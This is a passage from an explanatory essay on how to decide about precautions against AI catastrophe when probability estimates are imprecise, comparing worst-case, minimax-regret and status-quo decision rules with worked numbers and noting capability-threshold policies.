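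Real precautions rarely remove a whole risk. If this one removes only a tenth of it, the threshold for a loss of 1,000 rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, and the superforecaster should no longer take the precaution. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much an intervention would change the probability of disaster, which a single figure for the risk doesn't show. Companies also try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons, so even the risk without precautions is unclear.

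Some people think L is practically unlimited because extinction would prevent so many future lives. The threshold then drops to almost nothing, and the estimates hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny probability of God's existence makes it rational to believe, since the reward is infinite. The same reasoning also works against any precaution that might make extinction slightly more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would. The decision then depends on whether the precaution is more likely to prevent extinction or to cause it, and nobody can estimate either of these tiny probabilities.

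The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress are more helpful when the threshold is 5 percent, because the probability by 2100 is below it with slow progress (2 percent) and above it with rapid progress (10 percent). If someone accepts both figures and thinks these are the only two possibilities, the precaution is worth taking if she gives rapid progress a probability above 37.5 percent. She is then relying mostly on a forecast about AI in 2030, which people will be able to check.

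### Choosing without a single number

Someone who thinks the evidence supports no particular number still needs to limit the probability to some range, even a wide one. Without probabilities, the simplest rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, we would give up 1 unit to prevent a loss of 20 from an alien landing, or from anything else we can't strictly rule out.

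Suppose the range runs from 0.38 to 12 percent. There are several rules for choosing with an imprecise credence like this:

- Judge each option by its worst expected result within the range, as Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed.
- Minimise the greatest possible *regret*, the gap between the expected result of an option and that of the best option. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the idea of minimising regret in 1951.
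- Keep to the status quo unless every probability in the range favours a change. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this in 1986.

For a loss of 20, the worst-case rule recommends the precaution, because it costs 1 and the worst expected loss without it is 2.4. The regret rule compares two possible mistakes. If the right figure is 12 percent, declining the precaution is worse than taking it by an expected 1.4 units. If the right figure is 0.38 percent, taking it is worse by about 0.92. The regret from taking the precaution is smaller, so this rule also recommends it. Bewley's rule does not, if the status quo is to do nothing.

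In a choice this simple, each rule turns out to be equivalent to using one number from the range.

| Rule | Equivalent probability | Take the precaution if the loss is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Worst expected result | 12% (the highest) | 8.3 |
| Smallest greatest regret | 6.2% (the midpoint) | 16.2 |
| Status quo unless all agree | 0.38% (the lowest) | 263 |

So the rules only move the dispute about the numbers to the most extreme estimates. Adding one forecaster who gives a probability of 50 percent lowers the threshold from 8.3 to 2 for the worst-case rule, and from 16.2 to about 4 for the regret rule. Someone has to decide whose estimates are reasonable enough to include. The choice of rule also reflects a view about who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that restrictions need a justification nobody can reasonably reject is close to Bewley's rule, with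 freedom to develop AI as the status quo.

The rules become more useful when there are more than two options. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 0.2 and halves the risk of losing 20. At 0.38 percent, its total expected cost is 0.24, which is 0.16 more than doing nothing. At 12 percent, the total is 1.4, which is 0.4 more than the full precaution. The cheaper precaution's greatest regret is therefore 0.4, compared with 0.92 for the full precaution and 1.4 for doing nothing, so it is the best option under the regret rule. The full precaution is best at 12 percent and doing nothing is best at 0.38 percent, so neither end of the range alone would have led to this choice.

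If the cheaper precaution also brings everyday benefits worth more than 0.2, as better protection of hospitals against hackers might, it beats doing nothing whatever the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of policy, and people with very different credences can support it. But if the risk is 12 percent, the precaution still leaves half of it, and people have to decide whether to pay for more protection.

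People can agree in advance to act when a model reaches some measurable level of ability, without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic has such an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research. But people can also disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
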